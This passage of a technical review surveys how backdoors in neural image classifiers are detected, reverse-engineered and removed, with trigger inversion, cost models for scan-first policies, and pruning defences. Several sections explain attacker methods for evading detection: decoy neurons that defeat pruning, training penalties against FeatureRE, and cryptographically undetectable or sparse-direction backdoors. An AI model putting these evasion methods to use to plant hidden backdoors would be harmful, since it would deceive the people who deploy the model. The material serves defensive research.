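Many scanners try one trigger type after another and flag a model if any search finds a working trigger. Before each round of the TrojAI competition, the organisers told teams details such as trigger types and size ranges, which an attacker outside a competition would not disclose. On patch backdoors from the second round, Cheng and colleagues found that ABS gave correct verdicts 69% of the time with its original settings and 91% of the time with settings adapted to the announced details, including a rule that the whole patch has one colour.

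The trigger's type is therefore easiest to identify when the defender has already guessed the right family. If every search fails, the model may be clean, or its trigger may belong to a family that nobody tried. A successful search doesn't prove the type either. When ABS was set to search for filters, its verdicts were still 80% correct on the first kind of patch, so it must have found working "filters" in many models whose real trigger was a patch.

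### Searching in feature space

A WaNet warp changes different pixels in every image, but the network assigns all the warped images to the same class, so it must represent them similarly somewhere inside. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, a method that searches for that similarity instead of a fixed pattern of pixels.

Let $E$ be the layers up to the last convolutional layer, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and let $D$ be the remaining layers, which turn the features into a class. Then $f(x) = D(E(x))$. In networks with six different kinds of backdoor, the researchers found that most triggered images had similar values on a small set of features, whatever else was in the picture. FeatureRE looks for this set by applying the sticker formula to features instead of pixels:

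$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(D(E(x_i) \odot (1-m) + q \odot m),\; t\big).$$

The mask $m$ now selects features, and $q$ holds their values when the trigger is present. An unrestricted search could choose values for $q$ that no image would produce. FeatureRE prevents this by training a second network, $F$, to alter clean images, and setting $q$ to the average of the selected features over the altered images. It also limits how much $F$ may change an image, how much the selected features may vary between altered images, and how many features $m$ may select (5% by default).

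FeatureRE repeats its trigger search for every pair of source and target classes, so a successful search identifies a source class as well as a target class. With ten clean images per class, its detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 models was 93% for filter backdoors, 93% for WaNet and 95% for the input-aware attack. K-Arm, which searches for patches, scored 50%, 73% and 55% on the same attacks. K-Arm did slightly better on ordinary BadNets patches, with 100% against FeatureRE's 98%.

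An attacker who controls training can penalize the network for keeping the trigger's features separate from the others. This cut FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, but it also cut the network's clean accuracy to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary BadNets model.

A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extended the search to the space in which the trigger is simple. A colour filter changes every pixel, but some other representation of the image may turn it into a small, fixed change. If $\phi$ converts the image to that representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts it back, the trigger becomes

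$$B(x) = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(x) \odot (1-m) + p \odot m\big).$$

When $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this reduces to the sticker formula. UNICORN trains one network to act as $\phi$ and another to act as $\phi^{-1}$ while it searches for the mask and the pattern. It also requires that the features the trigger changes still produce the target class when the remaining features come from a different image. In tests on one network architecture, the recovered triggers worked on 94.3% of images on average with this requirement and 64.6% without it.

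On a CIFAR-10 network with a WaNet backdoor, UNICORN's recovered trigger worked on 99.95% of images, against 61.9% for the one from Neural Cleanse. For an Instagram filter called 1977, the figures were 96.5% and 63.6%. But $\phi$ is itself a trained network, so the defender still has to look at the altered images to judge whether the trigger is, say, a warp or a filter.

### Why a recovered trigger can work without resembling the real one

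Trigger inversion looks for an input change that forces the target class, but the attacker's trigger is seldom the only change that does so. Training rarely ties a backdoor to one exact pattern, so a patch of a slightly different shape or shade may also activate it. Wang and colleagues observed that backdoors with pixel triggers were more closely tied to their exact trigger than those with filters or warps. In one patch experiment, UNICORN recovered a trigger with the right colour in the right corner.

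The search also favours the trigger that works best, which may not be the one the attacker used. For a network whose real trigger was a white square, UNICORN recovered a trigger that produced the target class "airplane" in 99.92% of cases, compared with 98.92% for the real square.

The search may also return a natural trojan. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) gives the example of unusual glasses that one person wears in every training photograph. A flexible search can even produce a trigger where none was planted. When Cheng and colleagues searched CIFAR-10 models for WaNet-like distortions, the recovered triggers worked on an average of 94% of images in backdoored models and 80% in clean models.

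If a recovered trigger has a high success rate, that is good evidence that the model has a weakness and shows which class the weakness probably leads to, but it is weak evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like. A defender who tests a repair with only the recovered trigger may not notice that the attacker's trigger still works.

Reconstructed triggers can also differ from the real ones in the features they produce inside the network. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) plotted image features for an input-aware attack and found that images produced by FeatureRE and UNICORN lay well apart from images with the real triggers. They attribute this gap to both methods trying to describe the backdoor's features first, although the defender has no examples of them.

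Their own method, BTI-DBF, starts with the clean features, of which the defender does have examples. It looks for a mask that keeps the features needed for correct classification and leaves out those that lead to wrong answers:

$$\min_{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[L\big(D(E(x_i) \odot m),\, y_i\big) - L\big(D(E(x_i) \odot (1-m)),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

The first term is low when the selected features give the correct label. The second term is subtracted, so the total is lower when the leftover features give the wrong label. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to change images slightly, preserving the selected features while altering the leftover ones as much as possible. The class the network assigns to the altered images is the suspected target, so the defender doesn't have to run a search for every class.

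BTI-DBF works only if it can separate the backdoor features from the benign ones. *BAN* (2024) points out that the formula does not limit the size of the mask, so the mask can fill up with ones and leave no features to attribute to the backdoor. A constrained version of the first step fixed this in BAN's tests. Triggers that cover the whole image are a harder problem. In *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well, but its version of a Blended trigger was very different from the real one. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack that spreads a dense pattern over the full image. BTI-DBF could not find the target class of this attack, because the network spread the altered images almost evenly over all classes. A likely reason is that the pattern overlaps with clean content everywhere.

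### Learning the type from captured inputs

A defender who has caught the attacker's inputs can study the real trigger instead of searching for a substitute. BEAGLE is a method for doing this, for example after a company notices a few strange misclassifications and saves the images. For each model, Cheng and colleagues assume that the analyst has about ten captured images with the trigger, 100 clean images, and an image generator trained on similar pictures. They also assume that the analyst knows the true class and the target class. The incident itself will often reveal both, as when the analyst sees a stop sign that the model has labeled "speed limit".

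BEAGLE first splits each captured image $x'$ into a clean image and a trigger. If it had the right mask and pattern for a patch or a blend, it could undo the attack by rearranging the sticker formula:

$$x = \frac{x' - p \odot m}{1-m}.$$

The method starts with neither the clean image nor the trigger, so it makes a poor first guess and improves the two in turn, since a better estimate of one gives a better estimate of the other. Where the mask equals 1, the original pixels are gone and the formula can't recover them, so the image generator fills them in. To guide the process, the method checks that the model gives the reconstructed clean image its true class, that the recovered trigger also works on other clean images, and that recombining the two reproduces the captured image.

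BEAGLE uses a different formula for filters and warps. It treats each new pixel as a weighted sum of the original pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant, and looks for the weights. A simple colour filter needs only the weight on the original pixel, while a warp also needs the weights on its neighbours. BEAGLE tries both formulas on each set of images and keeps the one that works better.

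The second step groups the recovered triggers by type, using properties such as the centre and size of a patch or the weights of a filter. In a test with 35 models and seven attacks, BEAGLE formed 11 groups. Five attacks got one group each, and the other two got three each because the researchers had used three different trigger images for each.

BEAGLE then builds a scanner for each type by recording the average and spread of every property. In 20 TrojAI models with patch triggers, for example, the recovered patches covered an average of 1,317 pixels, about 2.6% of the image, with a standard deviation of 284. When the scanner runs trigger inversion on a new model, it adds a penalty if the mask is smaller than about 1,033 pixels or larger than about 1,600. The new model's patch can differ in shape, colour or position, and the defender needs no triggered inputs for that model.

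These scanners scored 0.88 to 0.98, as shown in the last column of the table, after BEAGLE had analyzed three other backdoored models for each attack. Pasting the recovered triggers onto images and running them through the new models scored only 0.55 to 0.83. The type of trigger carried over from one model to another much better than the individual trigger did.

The backdoor has to be of a type that BEAGLE has already seen. On 20 models with WaNet backdoors, the WaNet scanner caught 18, while a scanner built from filters caught two and one built from patches caught none. The defender also needs triggered inputs, and Reese and colleagues warned that a defender can't count on having them.

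### Finding the trigger in the training data

A defender who has the original training data may already have triggered images without knowing which ones they are. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) extracts BadNets and Blended triggers from such data without a separate clean set.

The researchers first train very small networks on the data. A network with one or two convolutional layers can memorise a fixed pattern but is bad at recognising cats or lorries, so the images it classifies correctly with the most confidence are likely to be poisoned. For each class, the researchers take the 20 images classified most confidently and test whether a single pixel influences the network far more in these images than in those classified least confidently. If so, they suspect that the class is a target.

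To recover the trigger, the researchers keep the pixels that strongly affect the prediction and vary little across the 20 images. A fixed sticker stays in the same place across photographs, while a natural feature such as a cat's ear changes position. The average colour of the selected pixels gives the pattern. To test it, the researchers paste it onto images from other classes and discard it if the network seldom switches to the suspected target.

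The method produces a target class and the trigger's location, size and approximate pattern. For a 3 × 3 white square blended at 50%, it found the pattern but could not fully recover the colour, because blending mixes the trigger with the images underneath.

The researchers measured how well the method then found the poisoned images using the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of them and raises few false alarms. With a single target class and triggers blended at just 10%, it scored 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.1% on Tiny ImageNet. When every class had its own target, the scores at the same blend fell to 56.2% and zero. The method also works only on static triggers, since a trigger that changes with each image has no pixels that stay the same across images.

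### Can people recognise a recovered trigger?

Even an accurate recovered trigger may look like coloured noise to the person choosing a mitigation. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could help people name the trigger. The competition used an image network with 12 known backdoors. Four were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley emoji; four by a style applied to the whole picture, such as elephant skin or wood grain; and four by an everyday object, such as a fork. For each trigger, an entry supplied ten pictures or captions, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best single method in an earlier study had reached 49%.

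FEUD, an entry from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, first uses a form of trigger inversion to find a patch that makes the model output the target class. It penalizes patches that resemble that class, so that it doesn't simply draw a bullfrog when the target is "bullfrog". A second model, which matches images with text, then describes the patch. Finally, an image generator uses the patch and the description to draw a cleaner picture. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition.

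A realistic picture of a trigger can still show the wrong object. Entrants also had to guess the network's four secret object triggers. FEUD's team used its output to correctly identify a spoon, a chair and a potted plant, but guessed "basket" for a carrot.

Casper and colleagues report that, across the competition and the earlier study, several methods helped people identify all the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to identify. Weak backdoors can't explain the difference, because the style triggers worked on 82–100% of images and the four known object triggers on only 31–43%. One possible reason in FEUD's case is that its first stage looks for something like a patch, so the later stages may describe and redraw a patch even when the real trigger is a texture that covers the whole image.

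## Should detection come before mitigation?

A defender who downloads a model can either scan it first and repair it only if the scan indicates a backdoor, or repair it without scanning. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) argues for scanning first, which it calls "detection-before-mitigation", because repairing a model without scanning it can damage a model that was clean.

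### The case for detecting first

The argument for detecting first is that mitigation can damage a network. Most methods adjust the network's weights using a small set of clean images, which can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues measured this loss on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They tested each method on a clean network using 100 clean images per class, then on a network with a BadNets backdoor using ten per class. The first five methods in the table modify a network without checking for a backdoor. The last two modify it only if they detect one, so they left the clean network unchanged.

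| Method | Points of clean accuracy lost: clean network, 100 images | BadNets network, 100 images | BadNets network, 10 images | ASR afterwards, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 41.8% |
| ANP | 18.8 | 4.8 | 26.6 | 1.2% |
| NAD | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 88.8% |
| ARGD | 3.4 | 4.3 | 41.8 | 2.3% |
| MCR | 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 80.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | No repair | 3.3 | 2.7 | 25.3% |
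| Li and colleagues' method | No repair | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9% |

With ten images per class, ANP and ARGD stopped the attack but severely reduced the network's accuracy, while NAD and MCR kept most of the accuracy but barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 95.7%. On a face recognition network with ten images per person, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy by 21.6 points and still left the ASR at 97.4%.

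The figures for the clean network come from a single model, and how much a defence harms such a network varies a lot with the set-up. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this harm more carefully in *TARE*. For each BadNets model, they trained a twin with the same settings and random seed but at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000, too few to plant a working backdoor. They then applied the same defence to both. Over eleven training runs, the twins lost an average of 0.13 points to ordinary fine-tuning, 0.33 to NAD, 2.5 to ANP and 5.7 to I-BAU. They lost 33 points to an eighth defence, ABL.

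ANP did much less damage here than in Li and colleagues' test, partly because the benchmark sets its pruning threshold from the attack's success on test images, which a defender without the trigger can't measure. With a threshold rule that never uses the attack's success, ANP lowered the twins' accuracy by 6.4 points. The damage also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons and then retrains the network, lowered a clean model's accuracy by 3.8 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points with all of it.

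Mitigation can even improve a clean model. Some networks in the benchmark stopped training too early because their learning rate never decreased, and fine-tuning raised the accuracy of their clean counterparts by about two points. Mitigating without first checking for a backdoor therefore carries little risk for a defender with plenty of data and a gentle method, but the risk is a serious concern when only ten images per class are available.

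Li and colleagues also object that blind mitigation wastes computing time on clean models. Whether detecting first saves time depends on the detector. A fast detector such as MM-BD adds little work, but Li and colleagues' own detector searches for a trigger for every pair of classes, which can easily take longer than a few rounds of fine-tuning.

Both drawbacks matter more if most models are clean, which is plausible, though nobody has measured it. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, blind mitigation imposes these drawbacks on 99 models that had no backdoor to remove.

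If a detector flags a model, the defender can also discard it. Reese and colleagues consider complete backdoor removal an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. TrojAI began with detection alone, and IARPA added mitigation in 2022 so that organisations could still deploy an altered model. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that he would like an independent laboratory to test AI models as Underwriters Laboratories tests products. A government buyer could then reject a model that failed instead of repairing it.

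Finally, detection can limit the repair to predictions of the suspected target class. Li and colleagues use the recovered trigger to build a corrected copy of the network, in which triggered images produce normal internal activity. They use this copy only when the original network assigns an image to the suspected class, and accept all its other predictions. On BadNets models, the copy wrongly changed the prediction for about 14% of clean images from the target class. But only one image in ten belongs to that class, so overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points. A method that skips detection has no suspected class, so it can't confine its errors this way.

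### Misses and false alarms

If a defender detects first and the detector misses a backdoor, the model goes unrepaired and its ASR stays at about 95%. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't show this risk because their detector identified the backdoored classes every time. Other detectors have done far worse on triggers they weren't designed for, as Neural Cleanse did on filters and warps.

Detecting first does not fully protect clean models either. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 13 of 34 clean twins of backdoored models, and the unnecessary repairs lowered their accuracy by about three points. Averaged over all the BadNets twins, including those it left alone, Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, ten times as much as fine-tuning every twin without running detection. Fine-tuning also removed the BadNets backdoor in all eleven runs, while Neural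 Cleanse removed it in eight.

That result favours blind mitigation only for BadNets. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD together removed the backdoor in 1 of 69 tests on four other attacks, including Blended. A repair has little value if the backdoor still works afterwards, even if it takes little compute and does no damage.

Better detectors may reduce misses, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every attacker without some assumption about what the attacker does. The only exceptions are problems in which the data can take very few different values. The paper adds that detection can still succeed in specific settings, which fits the experimental results. When a detector works well, it is because its assumptions, stated or not, match the attack.

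### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain backdoors are computationally undetectable. Let $t$ be the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and $f$ the share of clean models that it flags. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if $t-f$ is negligible for every efficient detector, including those that nobody has invented yet. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. Because such a detector flags backdoored and clean models at almost the same rate, an alarm gives almost no information about whether a model has the backdoor.

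The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" works on any classifier, against a defender who can only send inputs and read the outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a procedure to the classifier that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the procedure replaces the classifier's output with one the attacker chose. An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the defender can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The signature check isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from a defender who can read the weights.

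The second construction withstands a defender who has the weights and even the training data, but it covers a much smaller family of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the rest. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure exactly, except that the random numbers contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the network's decision. In a version that uses cosine functions, distinguishing the altered random numbers from ordinary ones would require solving lattice problems, on which much of modern cryptography relies. A similar version uses the more common ReLU units and relies on the presumed difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group of nodes planted in a large random graph.

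Two later papers extend the result to deeper networks, each under its own conditions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires a fixed random first layer that compresses its input, whole-number inputs, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. If the first layer turns $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs, even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is small under strong compression. The backdoor lets the attacker change an input considerably while barely changing the output, so it could hide a difference that should affect the output. Unlike the backdoors in most image experiments, it does not send inputs to a chosen target class.

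*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) studies models closer to the ones people download. The attack edits the final, fully connected layers of a pre-trained convolutional network or vision transformer. It shifts some of the weights along a secret direction with only a few nonzero coordinates, then adds random noise to hide the shift. Detecting the backdoor would require solving Sparse PCA, the problem of finding such a direction in otherwise random data that varies slightly more along it. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the signal is weak enough.

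On CIFAR-10, the attack had a success rate of 93.5% to 99.6%. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has only had the noise added, not with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy copy because that copy gives the same answers as the original. A defender who has the original weights could still reject any copy with unexplained differences from them.

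These constructions need an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned data can't give a trigger the same kind of protection. Such an attacker can plant the trigger only if the model can learn from the poisoned examples which inputs carry it, and a defender with as many labelled examples can then run the same training and learn the same rule.

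Kaneko tested this on four language models with rules about sequences of numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all the numbers, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The result concerns reconstructing the trigger from labelled examples, which a defender seldom has, and doesn't guarantee that a detector will notice the backdoor.

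Blind mitigation, which tries to neutralise backdoors without identifying them, may also fail on a backdoor that cannot be detected. Choudhary and colleagues recommend this approach, but when they fine-tuned their own backdoored models, the attack success rate fell in only some cases. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs as the original but gradient descent cannot change it. Retraining would then leave the backdoor intact, though a defender should notice that training has no effect.

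### Removing a backdoor without finding it

For some tasks, a defender can provably remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method relies on asking the model about random inputs instead of the one that matters. Suppose that the correct output is a linear function of the input, and that an attacker has tampered with the model's answer for one input $x^*$. The defender draws a random line through $x^*$ and picks two points on it, $x$ at distance $a$ and $x'$ at distance $b$. On a straight line, two values determine all the others, so the defender can estimate the answer for $x^*$ without asking for it:

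$$\frac{b\,f(x) - a\,f(x')}{b-a}.$$

The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. The attacker therefore can't steer them towards the corrupted answers, and a model accurate on average will be right about most of them. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the occasional bad result.

The guarantee holds however the attacker built the backdoor. The defender must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled samples. For this method, the true labels must also be close to a linear function, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a bounded, convex region. A second method covers polynomials. A third produces a new model when the labels depend on a few strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. The procedure must also use fewer resources than training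 a model from scratch, since a defender with the resources to do that doesn't need the suspect model.

Photographs don't meet these conditions, because whether a picture shows a stop sign is far from a linear function of its pixels. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. To answer within $\delta$ on an input of $n$ numbers, it needs a model accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an answer within 0.1 would require a model accurate to within about 0.0000016. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this magnification when the noise in the true labels is harmless, but the task must still be nearly linear. Blind methods for image networks, such as SEAM, which makes a network forget its task and then relearn it, have only experimental support.

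### When does detecting first pay?

A simple model shows how the arguments trade off. Let $p$ be the share of models with a backdoor, $c$ the cost of mitigating one model, $D$ the cost of scanning it, $H$ the harm from a backdoor left in place, and $r$ the share of that harm that mitigation removes. As before, $t$ and $f$ are the detector's true and false positive rates. One unit of cost is the loss of one point of clean accuracy for as long as the model is in use. The expected cost per model is then:

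| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave every model alone | $pH$ |
| Mitigate every model | $c + p(1-r)H$ |
| Scan, then mitigate flagged models | $D + c[pt+(1-p)f] + p(1-tr)H$ |

Detecting first is cheaper than mitigating every model when

$$c\,[1-pt-(1-p)f] > p(1-t)rH + D.$$

The left side is what the defender saves by not mitigating the models that pass the scan. The right side is the harm from missed backdoors that mitigation would have prevented, plus the resources the scan uses.

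Suppose that $t=0.9$, $f=0.1$, $r=0.9$, $c=2$ and $D=0$. These numbers are invented, although $c=2$ is close to the average loss that Xu and colleagues measured over seven defences. If 1% of models have a backdoor, the left side is $2 \times (1-0.009-0.099) = 1.784$ and the right side is $0.0009H$, so the two policies break even at a harm of about 1,980. If 20% have one, they break even at about 82. When the harm is very small, the best policy is to do nothing:

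| Share of models with a backdoor | Do nothing | Detect first | Mitigate every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $H$ below 27 | 27 to 1,980 | above 1,980 |
| 20% | $H$ below 3.2 | 3.2 to 82 | above 82 |

An app that sorts holiday photos may well fall in the middle range, while a car that reads traffic signs probably belongs in the last. A defender who distrusts the supplier should also be more willing to mitigate without waiting for an alarm.

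Missed backdoors affect the result more than false alarms. With 1% of models backdoored, raising the false positive rate $f$ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the break-even harm from 1,980 to about 1,320, while lowering the true positive rate $t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 instead lowers it to about 400. For an undetectable backdoor, $t$ and $f$ are practically equal, and with a free scan, detecting first beats mitigating every model only when $c > prH$. In that case, mitigating any model costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent, so doing nothing is better than either option.

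The choice of repair matters just as much. With $D=0$, the break-even harm is proportional to $c$, so a repair with $c=0.13$ points, as measured for fine-tuning on the BadNets twins, would lower the break-even harm from 1,980 to about 130. This holds only if the repair still removes 90% of the harm, and fine-tuning almost never removed the Blended backdoor or the three others tested with it.

The model makes several simplifications. It uses the same $c$ for clean and backdoored models, although ANP harmed Li and colleagues' clean network four times as much as their backdoored one. It also uses the same $r$ whether or not the detector found the backdoor. This leaves out any benefit from aiming the repair at a known target class, and a backdoor that escapes detection may be harder to remove than average. The model counts every false alarm purely as a loss, even one that reveals a natural trojan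 that deserved repair. Finally, it treats $p$ and $t$ as fixed, although a capable attacker will study popular detectors and design backdoors to evade them.

The option to discard a model is missing too, and it can change the answer. Suppose that $H=500$ and that a trustworthy replacement costs 5 units, with the other numbers as before:

| Policy | Cost if 1% have a backdoor | Cost if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
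| Mitigate every model | 2.5 | 12.0 |
| Scan, mitigate flagged models | 1.2 | 19.5 |
| Scan, discard flagged models | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Scan, discard flagged models, mitigate the rest | 2.4 | 3.8 |

When backdoors are rare, the cheapest policy is to scan the models and discard any that are flagged. When backdoors are common, it is better to scan first, discard the flagged models, and mitigate all the others too, because the scan will have missed some backdoors. Discarding a model only helps if the defender has a clean replacement. For a large model that only a few companies can train, the defender may not be able to afford one.

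## When does pruning or editing activations remove a backdoor?

Pruning, which sets the outputs of chosen neurons to zero, removes a backdoor without harming the network only if the backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary images don't need. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network seemed to fit this condition because some of its neurons became active only when a trigger was in the picture. If the backdoor's neurons also help to recognise stop signs, pruning them damages the network, and it may be better to adjust their activations (their outputs for a given image). In the convolutional networks used in most of these experiments, a "neuron" usually means a channel, the output of one filter applied across the whole image.

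### Removing neurons that stay quiet on clean images

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a defence that needs clean images but not the trigger. The defender runs the images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount, then fine-tunes the network by training it briefly on clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

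The pruning goes through roughly three phases. It first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, and the ASR falls. Finally, it removes neurons used to classify clean inputs, and accuracy falls too. In tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the ASR dropped sharply only after 68–82% of the neurons in the layer had been removed. A defender without the trigger can't see that drop, so must keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers. With the loss of accuracy limited to about four points, pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

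An attacker who controls the training can make the backdoor share neurons with the normal task. Liu and colleagues built such an attack. They trained a clean network, removed its inactive neurons, and trained the rest on poisoned data, so that the remaining neurons had to learn both tasks. They then put the removed neurons back as decoys, with settings that kept them inactive. Pruning removed the decoys first, and could then remove the backdoor only by damaging the normal task too. In the face recognition network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped.

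Fine-tuning helps against this attack because clean images activate the backdoor neurons, so training on those images changes the neurons' weights. In an ordinary attack, clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons, so fine-tuning alone hardly changes their weights. The table shows the ASR in both cases.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
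| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Shared neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The traffic-sign figures are higher partly because any wrong label counts as a success for that attack. Quiet neurons can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning alone also removed the ordinary face backdoor.

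Fine-Pruning needs more clean data for some triggers than for others. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images. For a BadNets patch, the attack success rate afterwards was 1.8%, 5.3% and 30.7% respectively. For a Blended trigger, which covers the whole image, it was 0.4%, 65.4% and 99.95%, so the defence had almost no effect with 50 images.

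### Removing neurons that are easily disturbed

Fine-Pruning has to remove so many quiet neurons because many of them have nothing to do with the backdoor. Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for a more specific sign of the backdoor. It changes each neuron's weights and bias (a constant added to the neuron's weighted input) by up to 40%, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. With these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one did, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class even though no trigger was present.

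A backdoor neuron can become active without the trigger if its weights grow and its negative bias moves closer to zero. A typical neuron outputs its weighted input plus its bias, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose that on a clean image a backdoor neuron has a weighted input of 1.0 and a bias of −1.2. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero. If its weights grow by 40% and its bias shrinks by 40%, the total becomes $1.4 - 0.72 = 0.68$, and the neuron is active on the clean image.

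ANP gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and looks for masks that keep the network accurate both with and without the disturbance:

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,L(m,0) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} L(m,\delta)\Big].$$

Here $L(m,\delta)$ is the loss on clean images with masks $m$ and disturbance $\delta$, $\epsilon$ is the largest relative change allowed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search lowers the masks of neurons that cause errors when disturbed. ANP then removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, with no fine-tuning.

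Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) can work with little data because it learns one value per neuron, and ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with 11 million weights. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the sixth, a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. With 50 images, the attack success rate stayed below 6% for all six attacks, but clean accuracy fell by four to eight points.

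The disturbance matters most when backdoor and normal neurons are hard to tell apart. When Wu and Wang learned the masks without it, pruning more than 5% of the neurons still stopped the attack but also removed neurons the normal task needed, so accuracy fell. Too strong a disturbance makes pruning less effective against the attack. With ten search steps instead of one at the 40% limit, so many neurons looked suspicious that ANP could no longer pick out the backdoor neurons, and the ASR of a Blended backdoor rose from 0.5% to 31%.

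### Pruning without any data

A defender with no clean images can use channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, calculate from the weights alone. A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output, so some channels must react strongly to small changes. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in the image. Calculating it exactly is hard, but for channel $k$ in layer $l$ it can't exceed

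$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)}) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of a set of weights. The product over the earlier layers is the same for every channel in layer $l$, so the defender only has to compare the values of $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. In practice, Zheng and colleagues approximate these values to save time.

CLP removes a channel if its value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. At most a tenth of any set of numbers can be more than three standard deviations above their mean, so with $u=3$ CLP removes at most a tenth of a layer's channels. It therefore suits a backdoor that depends strongly on a few channels in each layer.

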